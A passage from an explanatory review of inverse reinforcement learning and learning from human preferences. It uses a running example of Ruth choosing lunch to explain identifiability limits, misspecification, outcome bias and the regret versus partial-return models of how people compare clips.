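| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | She hates what she does and always picks the worst option |
| Reverses the sign of every reward, then plans as the real Ruth does | The true rewards with their signs reversed | She would rather go hungry, but reliably works against her own wishes |

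Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. The fourth fits Ruth's behaviour because its two reversals cancel. If a robot had to help her without assuming anything about her planner, then whatever it did, some reward function compatible with her behaviour would make its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) at least half the largest regret possible.

Watching more environments helps when the observer knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh, who showed that if a person chooses perfectly, observing them in a wide enough range of environments reveals their rewards, apart from a constant and a scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) mentions a related result by Cao and colleagues, who reduced the ambiguity by combining environments for people who fit the maximum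 causal entropy model. But if the planner is unknown, new environments don't remove the problem, because a Ruth who wanted the opposite and worked against herself would make the same choice as the real Ruth in every canteen and noodle shop.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair.

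A few extra lines can turn a program that outputs the true planner and rewards into one that describes the Ruth who wants nothing. The added lines apply the planner to the rewards, record the resulting policy, and output that policy as a habit, with a reward of zero everywhere. The same change works on any compatible pair, including the simplest, so this degenerate pair is at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation. The other two degenerate pairs are just as easy to build. Reversing the signs also takes only a few lines, in either direction, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite.

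Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is much more complicated than the degenerate ones, but they label this a conjecture. A realistic account of a person would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. An account that matched human judgement would therefore contain many details that the behaviour alone doesn't settle.

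The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which a single symbol stands for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that operations like reversing a sign take only a short program. This requirement seems mild, and it is enough to keep the sign-reversed pair as a candidate even if the conjecture is false.

People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One example is "Ruth would rather eat than go hungry", which rules out the sign-reversed Ruth. The observer therefore has to assume at least part of a planner, and his assumption will never be exactly right.

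### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the three most common models of behaviour can tolerate. They assume the observer has unlimited data and judge the inferred rewards by two standards. One requires the inferred rewards to lead to the same best policies as the true rewards, and the other requires them to rank every policy in the same order.

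| Model the observer assumes | When he finds the right best policies | When he ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The person sometimes takes every action, but takes the best ones most often | Only beta is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | Only the weight on entropy, which acts like 1/beta, is wrong |
| Perfect choice | Only if the model is exactly right | Never, even if the model is right |

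The Boltzmann model does well by the weaker standard. Slips don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as the best action remains the most common one. But this guarantee doesn't cover Ruth if she overestimates her chance of a table and so usually makes the worse choice. The model also tolerates a wrong beta only if rewards can take any size.

None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a slight mistake isn't guaranteed to leave the rewards roughly right, although Skalse and Abate had expected in 2022 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order, 0.5 means that they are roughly unrelated, and 1 means that they rank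 the policies in the opposite order. However small the error in the transition probabilities, the distance isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5.

An error of one percentage point in the odds of finding a free table can change which lunch is best for Ruth. If a table is free 10% of the time, her trip is worth 0.5 on average whether noodles are worth 5 and going hungry 0, or noodles are worth 95 and going hungry −10, so her choices can't separate these two reward functions. If a table is free 11% of the time, the trip is worth 0.55 under the first reward function and 1.55 under the second, which makes it better than the canteen.

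Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid where a step to the right may slip diagonally. Two reward functions can both favour moving right on this grid, yet favour opposite directions when steps never slip. They prove a similar result for the discount factor, where any error removes the guarantee.

These are worst cases that rely on reward functions with large values that happen to cancel. If the observer knows that going hungry is worth 0 to Ruth, using 11% instead of 10% changes his estimate of the noodles' value only from 5 to about 4.5. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions may remove the bad cases, as long as the true one is still included. This helps to explain why errors grew only gradually in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, which had a single unknown.

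Skalse and Abate also object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are very close by that measure, but they lead to opposite choices. Skalse and Abate therefore argue that a bound on squared error doesn't show that a robot could safely act on the inferred rewards.

### Why uncertain decisions can reveal more

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that chance can make preferences easier to infer if the person and the observer both know the odds.

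Laidlaw and Russell study inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches someone make separate yes-or-no decisions and infers how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Their main example is an emergency-room doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Her information about a patient, x, implies a probability q(x) that the patient is having one. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c. Correct decisions incur no loss. Laidlaw and Russell prove that one number is enough, because any losses for the four outcomes lead to the same decisions as some value of c, provided correct decisions are better than wrong ones.

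If the doctor treats the patient, her expected cost is c × (1 − q). If she doesn't, it is (1 − c) × q. Treating is at least as good when

c × (1 − q) ≤ (1 − c) × q

which simplifies to q ≥ c. The probability at which she starts treating people is therefore c itself. If she starts at 10%, she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Obvious cases provide no information about c. If every patient were clearly having a heart attack or clearly not, a doctor with a c of 0.1 and one with a c of 0.9 would treat the same people. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then recover c, however many decisions it uses. c has to be inferred from patients whose risk is close to the doctor's threshold, because doctors with different priorities treat them differently.

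How many decisions the observer needs depends on how common such patients are. Let p_c be the density of patients near the threshold, so that a band of width ε on either side contains a share of at least p_c × ε. To estimate c to within ε, the observer needs to see at least one patient in each band. The chance that m patients all miss a given band is at most exp(−m × p_c × ε), so he fails with a probability of at most δ if

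m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, about 740 are needed. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The same reasoning would work for Ruth if the noodle shop announced each morning how likely it was to have a free table. If she chose perfectly, she would start making the trip when the chance reached 20%, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. The observer could infer from this threshold that noodles were worth 5 to her.

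### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to doctors who make consistent mistakes. In one version, the observer knows that the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best decisions she can from them. He recalculates each patient's risk from the same two measurements and looks for her threshold on that scale. The formula for the number of decisions he needs stays the same.

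In a harder version, he also has to work out which measurements she uses. The number of decisions he needs then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so making the estimate ten times more precise takes about a hundred times as many decisions. He also needs a smoothness condition. Roughly, if doctors who use different information could make nearly the same decisions at one value of c, they must also be able to do so at nearby values. Laidlaw and Russell give a case where this condition fails and the decisions don't reveal c.

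These doctors are more realistic than Boltzmann-rational ones, who would occasionally send home a patient with an obvious heart attack. But their mistakes are convenient for the observer, because the doctors make perfect use of whatever they notice. An observer who assumes only that a doctor's average cost is close to the lowest possible can't identify c, even with unlimited data.

Laidlaw and Russell avoid the impossibility that Armstrong and Mindermann proved by assuming a planner that minimises expected cost using some of the information. They also assume that correct decisions are better than wrong ones, which excludes a doctor who wants heart attacks to go untreated and always acts against her own wishes.

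The remaining assumption is that both sides know the true odds. Suppose the doctor's c is 0.1, but she thinks every patient's risk is half what it really is. She starts treating people when their true risk is 20%, and an observer who trusts her judgement infers a c of 0.2. He concludes that she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it nine times as bad. More patients would let him locate the 20% threshold more precisely, but would not correct this error.

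A decision made under uncertainty is informative because it depends on both the odds and the person's values. An observer who knows which odds the person is using can work out the values. If he is wrong about those odds, he will misjudge the values too, as happened when Ruth took the long way home to avoid a safe towpath.

### Changing one thing at a time

An experimenter can separate explanations that a passive observer can't, by changing one possible cause while holding the others fixed. Even infants seem to use this logic. Gweon and Schulz (2011), in *16-Month-Olds Rationally Infer Causes of Failed Actions*, gave 83 infants a toy that should have played music when they pressed a button, but never did. They tested whether the infants would blame themselves or the toy.

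In their first experiment, an adult made a green toy play music, then gave the infant either the same green toy or a yellow one. A red toy lay on a cloth within the infant's reach. Of the infants given the green toy, 64% passed it to a parent, as if they themselves were the problem. Only 21% of those given the yellow toy did, and the rest reached for the red one.

The infants given the green toy might have been less interested in a new toy, or might have wanted a parent to mend the broken one. Gweon and Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which every infant received the green toy, and only the earlier pattern of successes and failures varied. When one adult had succeeded twice and another had failed twice, 68% of infants first turned to a parent. About 30% did so when a single adult had succeeded twice and failed twice, or when two adults had each succeeded once and failed once. The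 groups were small, but in both experiments infants tended to seek help when success had depended on who pressed the button, and to try another toy when it hadn't.

An observer of Ruth can use the same two comparisons. If he sees other people come back from the noodle shop hungry just as often, her hunger reflects the shop's odds, not something she does there. To find out why she goes, he has to keep watching Ruth but change the task.

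Not every change helps. One possible Ruth believes the odds are 40% and values noodles at 5, while another knows they are 10% and values noodles at 20. Both have a beta of 5. The table shows how often each would set out for the noodle shop.

| Change to the task | Believes 40%, values noodles at 5 | Knows 10%, values noodles at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| The canteen meal improves from 1 to 1.8 | 73% | 73% |
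| Ruth learns that the odds are 10% | 8% | 99% |
| The shop offers a prize known to be worth 3 instead of noodles | 73% | 3% |
| The shop guarantees a table, and the canteen offers a meal known to be worth 10 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Improving the canteen meal changes what both women do but doesn't separate them, because the noodle trip is still worth 2 to each. The last three changes work because each fixes either the odds Ruth has in mind or the value of what she might win.

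Telling Ruth the odds works only if she believes what she hears. The observer could instead ask her what she thinks the odds are and use her answer in his calculations. This is easy to do, but people may not act on the numbers they state, and their answers will be imprecise if the question is. Her answer is most useful alongside a choice that would differ if her belief did, so that he can check each against the other.

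Offering a known prize is a calibration task, like the training tasks that Reddy and colleagues used. It also helps rule out the degenerate explanations. If Ruth acted purely out of habit, she wouldn't respond to a change of prize, and if she worked against her own wishes, she would avoid prizes she was known to like. But the observer has to know what the prize is worth to her from a source other than her behaviour. He also has to assume that she plans the same way, and believes the same things, when she goes back to choosing lunch. The assumption about planning failed for the optimists whom Ghosal and colleagues simulated.

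### Judges' mistakes and judges' priorities

Researchers can't run calibration tasks on judges in real courts. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges were supposed to consider the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. A judge who releases high-risk defendants may be misjudging that risk, but she may also be especially reluctant to detain people, or may have learned something reassuring in the courtroom that isn't in the records. The records are also incomplete because nobody knows whether the defendants she detained would have appeared in court.

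Rambachan proves that release decisions alone can never show that a judge made a mistake. If the judge's priorities may depend on every recorded characteristic of a defendant, some set of priorities will make any pattern of decisions look sensible. Some assumption about how the detained defendants would have behaved will also make any pattern look sensible, if there are no limits on what can be assumed.

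He therefore adds two assumptions. The first is an exclusion restriction, which specifies characteristics that may affect a judge's beliefs about risk but not her priorities. For example, a judge might treat defendants differently because of their race, but care about past missed court dates only as a sign of what a defendant will do next. The second limits how the detained defendants could have behaved if released. New York assigns judges to cases almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. When a lenient judge releases the kind of person a strict judge would detain, that person's behaviour helps to show what the strict judge's detainees would have done.

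The test follows from a threshold rule like the doctor's. Among defendants whose differences don't affect her priorities, a judge with accurate beliefs releases those below some level of risk and detains those above it, whatever private information she has. So in any group of these defendants, the average risk must be no higher than the threshold among those she releases, and no lower than it among those she detains. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, those she releases from one group miss court 40% of the time, while those she detains from another group would have missed it at most 25% of the time. No threshold fits both numbers, so no priorities or private information of the permitted kind can explain her decisions.

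Using data from 2008 to 2013, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. Their beliefs responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. The 20% is a lower bound because a judge can make mistakes that don't produce such a contradiction.

But it is a lower bound only if the exclusion restriction holds. A judge who thought it unfair to penalize people for old missed court dates might release them despite knowing the risk, and the test would count her priorities as a mistake. Rambachan reports similar conclusions under several different exclusion restrictions, so one bad assumption is less likely to explain them all. The data still can't show that any of these restrictions is true.

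He also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made these mistakes. Replacing them only for defendants with very high or very low predicted risk did at least as well as the judges' own decisions, and improved a worst-case measure of social welfare, which combined missed court dates and detentions, by up to 20%. Letting the algorithm make all their decisions could reduce the same measure by up to 25%, depending on the weight given to each harm. Dividing the blame correctly is therefore useful, because it shows where a judge needs better predictions and where overruling her might only replace her priorities or private information.

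### Learning from people who all fall short

Another way to deal with mistakes is to set a limit on how much reward they lose in total, without explaining them. Some methods keep every reward function that is consistent with the behaviour, called the feasible reward set, instead of choosing one. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that data from imperfect demonstrators can shrink this set, but they assumed that at least one demonstrator chose perfectly. Kim and colleagues drop that assumption.

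One method gives each demonstrator a bound, the most their policy can fall short of the best one. A reward function stays in the set only if it keeps every demonstrator within their bound. Suppose an observer knows that a canteen meal is worth 1 and going hungry is worth 0. He sees Ruth go to the noodle shop every day. If he allows her an average loss of 0.5, noodles must be worth at least 5 to her. A colleague with the same tastes goes there one day in ten. If the observer allows the colleague an average loss of 0.1, noodles can be worth at most about 11. Neither of them chooses perfectly, but their choices together narrow the value to between 5 and about 11. The observer doesn't need to know whether Ruth slipped or misjudged the odds.

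Adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and it never removes the true reward function if the bounds are correct. Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the set comes to the rewards that would make the true best policy optimal. One applies if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to the best policy. The other applies even if no demonstrator is close to it, provided that the demonstrators expose each seriously wrong reward function and their bounds are nearly exact. In Ruth's case, the lower limit equals the true value of 5 because her trips lose, on average, exactly the 0.5 that the observer allows. If he had allowed only 0.2, he would have put the value of noodles at 8 or more and excluded the true value.

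Without further restrictions, the feasible set also contains a reward function that gives every action the same reward, which corresponds to the Ruth who wants nothing. No demonstrator can lose anything under it, so they all stay within their bounds. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline, such as someone who acts at random. This assumes that the demonstrators are better than the baseline, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

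Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one test, each simulated demonstrator knew about a different portal and planned as if the others didn't exist. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred rewards. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gave high rewards to whatever the demonstrators did often, including their shared detours.

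They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems with five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of the five required tools. With all five demonstrators, their method scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy method averaged 32% across the tests, below the 50% expected from random scoring.

These results are encouraging for cases where people are ignorant in different ways, since each person's knowledge fills gaps in the others'. However, neither test involved misjudged chance, because neither the moves on the grid nor the arithmetic tools had random results. If everyone shared the same false belief, adding more demonstrators would not supply the missing knowledge.

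The bounds are also hard to obtain. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the method performs. That works if the observer can measure performance independently. Otherwise the problem is circular, because how much Ruth loses by going to the noodle shop depends on how much she values noodles, which is what the observer is trying to infer.

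## Do people's comparisons reward good decisions or good luck?

Preference comparisons can be as hard to interpret as demonstrations. A judge may prefer a run because it ended well or because the person in it chose well. An observer who can't tell which may train a robot to repeat a bad decision that turned out well by luck.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. Learning from these comparisons requires an assumption about how people choose, usually that they prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward.

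### Three ways to score a clip

A clip's partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the judge's estimate of the reward to come after the clip. Any of the three can replace the return in the Boltzmann formula for comparisons.

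For Ruth's lunches, with noodles worth 5 and a table free one day in ten, the scores are:

| Clip | Partial return | Regret, as a negative score | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen lunch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noodle shop, table free | 5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| Noodle shop, no table | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Ruth still walking to the noodle shop | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

When beta is 1, a judge who follows regret prefers the lucky noodle lunch to the canteen 38% of the time, instead of 98%. Ruth also sets out for noodles 38% of the time at that beta, because regret and Boltzmann rationality give the same probabilities for two actions in the same state.

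Partial return and bootstrapped return differ in the last row. Ruth has collected nothing yet, but a judge who knows the odds expects her to collect 0.5, and one who thinks the shop has a table two days in five expects her to collect 2. Bootstrapped return therefore includes any luck shown in the clip, but averages over later luck using the judge's beliefs.

Knox and colleagues first define regret for a world without chance, as the value of the starting state minus both the partial return and the value of the final state. For Ruth, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the hungry lunch and 1 − 5 − 0 = −4 for the lucky one, although she made the same decision both times. They then remove the effect of chance by adding each step's luck term, which is −0.5 on the hungry day and +4.5 on the lucky one, so both lunches have a regret of 0.5.

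Partial return can favour a bad decision that turned out well. For example, a judge who follows it prefers a clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning to a clip of someone sensibly keeping their money.

### A bad bet that wins most comparisons

Suppose the learner, the program that infers rewards from the labels, sees each decision but not its result. One option always gives a reward of 1. The other is a bet that gives 2 nine times in ten and loses 100 otherwise, so it averages −8.2. Judges see one result of the bet in each comparison and follow partial return with a beta of 1. They prefer a winning bet to the certain 1 in 73% of cases, and almost never prefer a losing one. Overall, they prefer the bet in 0.9 × 73%, or about 66%, of comparisons. The learner will therefore rate the bet above the certain reward, and a robot that acts on this rating will take the bet every time.

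This calculation is new and doesn't come from any of the papers. It assumes that judges look only at results, that wins and losses appear in the clips as often as they do in reality, and that nothing the learner sees reveals how the bet turned out. The exact beta matters less than these assumptions, because judges prefer the bet in most comparisons whenever beta is above about 0.22. The bet's share rises towards 90% as judges become more consistent. Judges who chose by regret with a beta of 1 would prefer the bet about once in 10,000 comparisons.

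A label records which clip was better but not by how much, so the bet loses only one label when it loses 100. The same applies to rare gains. A bet that pays 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise averages 10, yet it would win only 34% of labels against a sure 1. In a single comparison, partial return therefore favours an unlikely bet that happens to win, but over many labels it favours bets that usually win a little.

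A learner that assumes these judges follow regret will misjudge what they value. Suppose it knows the odds, the sure payment and the prize, and has to infer the size of the loss. To explain why 66% of labels favour the bet, it has to put the loss at about 1.5 instead of 100.

The opposite mistake does less harm at first. Suppose the judges follow regret, while the learner sees the results and assumes partial return. Winning and losing bets do equally badly in the comparisons, so the learner infers a reward of −8.2 for both. A robot with these rewards correctly refuses the bet. Extending earlier work by Knox's group, Marklund and Van Roy prove that using advantages as rewards leaves the ranking of policies unchanged as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. But if someone rigged the bet so that it always won, the robot would still refuse it.

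A learner that sees the results and correctly assumes partial return can estimate what each result is worth and then apply the true odds itself. Large losses are still hard to measure. A loss of 8 would make the bet as good as the sure 1, and judges would then prefer a losing clip about once in 8,000 comparisons. The learner would need many thousands of losing clips to tell from these frequencies that the real loss is greater than 8.

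### What consistent judges leave out

Knox and colleagues prove a stronger result for judges who never make mistakes. In their example, a safe action brings 0, and a risky one is equally likely to bring a loss of 10 or a prize. A judge who follows partial return always prefers the prize to safety and safety to the loss. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet her answers are the same in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons can't reveal which action is better.

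A judge who follows regret would give different answers. If the prize is 11, she prefers both risky clips to the safe one, including the clip that ends in a loss. If the prize is 9, she prefers the safe clip to both. Knox and colleagues connect this to utility theory, in which choices between gambles show how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, while a ranking of outcomes doesn't.

As with demonstrations, random slips in people's comparisons can supply the missing information, but only if the slips follow the assumed formula. Knox and colleagues call relying on this "an undesirable crutch". For regret, they prove that unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, with or without slips. This is because the clips with zero regret rank highest, and those are exactly the clips in which every action is a best one.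 The result requires judges who know the odds well enough to recognise a best action when chance is involved.

They also tested the two models on simulated judges in five-by-five grids. A safe cell paid 50, and entering a risky cell brought a win or a loss with equal chance. For each of four pairs of payoffs they used ten grids and 3,000 comparisons per grid, and the learner always assumed the model that had generated the labels. With regret, it learned near-optimal behaviour in every grid. With partial return, the results varied:

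| Win | Loss | Average of risky cell | Near-optimal grids, judge never slips | Near-optimal grids, judge sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 | −50 | 475 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 | −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 | −1,000 | −450 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The third row is an easy test because the risky cell is worth almost as much on average as the safe one, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the average payoff. The second and fourth rows support the proof. With payoffs this large, even judges who sometimes make mistakes almost never make one when comparing a win, a loss and the safe cell, so their labels give little information about how large the differences are.

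These tests show which model would be more useful if people followed it, but leave open which one people do follow. In a separate test without chance, Knox and colleagues gave each learner labels generated by the other model. The learner that assumed regret did worse on partial-return labels than the learner that assumed partial return did on regret labels, so wrongly assuming regret is the greater risk.

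### How people compared delivery routes

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 online workers and taught them a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move cost a dollar or two, and coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. The workers then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

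The regret model predicted these comparisons slightly better than the partial return model did. It assigned people's actual answers a typical probability of 56%, against 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Neither model predicted individual answers well.

Knox and colleagues fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the value of the starting state, the rewards in the clip and the value of the final state. Scaled so that the rewards have a weight of 1, the fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. Partial return would give 0, 1 and 0, and regret would give −1, 1 and 1. Bootstrapped return, for a judge who knows the true values, would give 0, 1 and 1. People therefore gave the value of the van's final state almost as much weight as the rewards it had earned. Their weight for the starting state was about halfway between the weights for regret and bootstrapped return.

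Marklund and Van Roy see signs of the same habit in the 2017 experiments, where the learned reward functions included rewards the judges expected to come later.

The choice of model also affected the inferred rewards. With datasets of roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With larger datasets, both models did well, but only because Knox and colleagues had added pairs in which a clip ends early. Without those pairs, partial return scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, while regret scored 0.999. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change partial-return comparisons between equally long clips, so the inferred reward for each move can be positive, and the van can then collect more reward by driving indefinitely than by reaching its destination.

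The study doesn't test how people treat luck. Each move in the game had only one possible result, so every luck term was zero and no one saw a good decision end badly. The study is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, but it is equally consistent with people ignoring luck or counting it in full.

### When people know how it turned out

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew this figure and understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had. They still rated the decision more highly if the patient survived. They showed the same bias when they rated monetary gambles, even though those the researchers asked said outcomes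 shouldn't count. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first experiment in 2023 with 692 people online and also found the bias, including among people who said outcomes shouldn't matter.

These people rated one decision at a time instead of comparing clips, so the experiments don't show how large the effect would be in a preference dataset. But they make it unlikely that even judges who know the odds follow regret exactly.

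Suppose a judge scores a clip by its advantage plus w times its luck term, so that she follows regret when w is 0 and counts luck in full when w is 1. With beta at 1, w would have to exceed 0.92 before the bet with the loss of 100 won most comparisons. If the rare loss were 20, the bet would still be worse on average than the sure 1, but a w of 0.65 would be enough. A moderate outcome bias is therefore most likely to favour a bad decision when that decision is only slightly bad on average.

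### Changing how people judge

Researchers can also try to make people's comparisons fit the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game by showing people each clip's partial return or regret, teaching them to calculate one of the two, or changing only the question. The table shows how often people chose the clip with the better score, first without and then with the intervention.

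| Intervention | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the score | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Teach it, then switch to a new game | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Change the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Displaying the score worked for both models, but this isn't possible in practice when the score depends on unknown rewards. Changing the question is the easiest option. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people towards the partial return model, while asking which "reflects better decision-making" had no clear effect. People were already closer to the regret model when the researchers simply asked which path they preferred, so a further shift towards it could only be smaller. The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each comparison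 as independent although each person made about 50, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

People who learned to calculate partial return gave answers that matched that model more often, yet the rewards inferred from those answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's problem with constants. These people also agreed less with the rule they had learned, averaging 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for people who learned regret.

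In one version of the experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, but either can turn out well. Ten people answered each of three questions. The first was the neutral question, the second was about decision-making, and the third was which path people would "prefer to start with". The third was meant to make people count luck in full, by judging how much the clip had improved the van's prospects.

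Neither of the two new questions produced a significant shift towards its intended model. The third question significantly shifted people towards regret, the opposite of its purpose. The study was designed to test wording, not to measure how much luck affects people's judgements, and groups of ten are too small to settle that. The results do show that researchers can't assume people will read a question as intended.

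Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement on purpose. People's judgements of results show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while their judgements of decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake. For the bet with the rare loss, asking about the decision would correct the 66%, provided judges knew the odds and could ignore the result.

### Separating goals from beliefs

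Judges may also be wrong about the odds or about how the world works. Marklund and Van Roy illustrate this with a robot in a grid that has to reach a treasure to its right. A judge who thinks the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, will prefer a clip in which it moves left. A learner that assumes the judge compares clips by regret and has correct beliefs will infer that the judge wants the robot at the left edge.

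Bootstrapped return provably avoids this mistake under two axioms. The first is that there is some reward function for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected total reward, where a lottery is a probability distribution over endless runs.

The second axiom links clips to lotteries. The person imagines a future, made up of a policy and transition probabilities. They prefer clip 1 to clip 2 exactly when they would prefer a lottery that begins with clip 1 over one that begins with clip 2, with both continuing as imagined. The imagined future may be wrong, but the end of the clip must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

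By the theorem, there is a reward function r and a value function V whose bootstrapped returns rank all clips as the person does, and in every such pair, r also ranks the lotteries as the person does.

The proof subtracts the average reward of the imagined future from the reward at every step. The total for a clip and its continuation is then the sum of the adjusted rewards inside the clip and a value for its last state. False beliefs distort that value, but they affect the adjusted rewards only by changing the average that is subtracted. Subtracting the same amount from every step doesn't change the ranking of endless runs.

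This works because a clip shows what happened. If two clips end in the same state, the judge's expectations about the future cancel, and her choice depends only on the rewards in the clips. Bootstrapped return can therefore count luck in the score without rewarding bad bets. The judge prefers the winning bet to the losing one, and the learner works out how much each result matters to her and then applies the true odds. The method fails if the learner can't see the results, as in the 66% example, because the bet is over when the clip ends and bootstrapped return equals partial return.

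Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea on two simulated judges who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed the grid wrapped around. Although the two made different choices, the method recovered the same rewards from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips, a lot for a grid of 25 squares, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state.

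They also work out what happens when judges follow one model and the learner assumes another. The table shows whether unlimited data would lead to rewards that match what the judges want. The two middle rows assume the learner knows the true odds.

| What judges follow | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
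| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption in the table, but it doesn't help if judges follow regret and hold false beliefs. The delivery study suggests this is a concern, since people gave some weight to the best result available from the starting state. Marklund and Van Roy mention that adding a second value function, for the starting state, would extend the model to judges who compare the end of a clip with its beginning. The extended model would not cover judges who ignore the luck in the clip.

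### What judges expect of the agent

Regret also assumes that whoever acts after the clip will make perfect decisions. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) suggest that people instead picture what the trained agent will be able to do. Their model keeps the regret formula but calculates each advantage for the policy the judge expects the agent to follow.

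Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but worse for a clumsy one. A judge who overrates the car's driving will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference may lead the car to drive off the cliff. The judge can't control what the car does later, so its mistakes are a risk to her, just as bad luck is.

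Dandekar and colleagues define a judge's ideal belief as one that leads to the labels that train the best agent. They prove that if a judge misjudges the value of one action by δ, the agent's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.99, an error of 0.1 could lower the expected return by up to 10. The proof assumes that judges never mislabel by accident and that the agent learns each state separately and follows every label.

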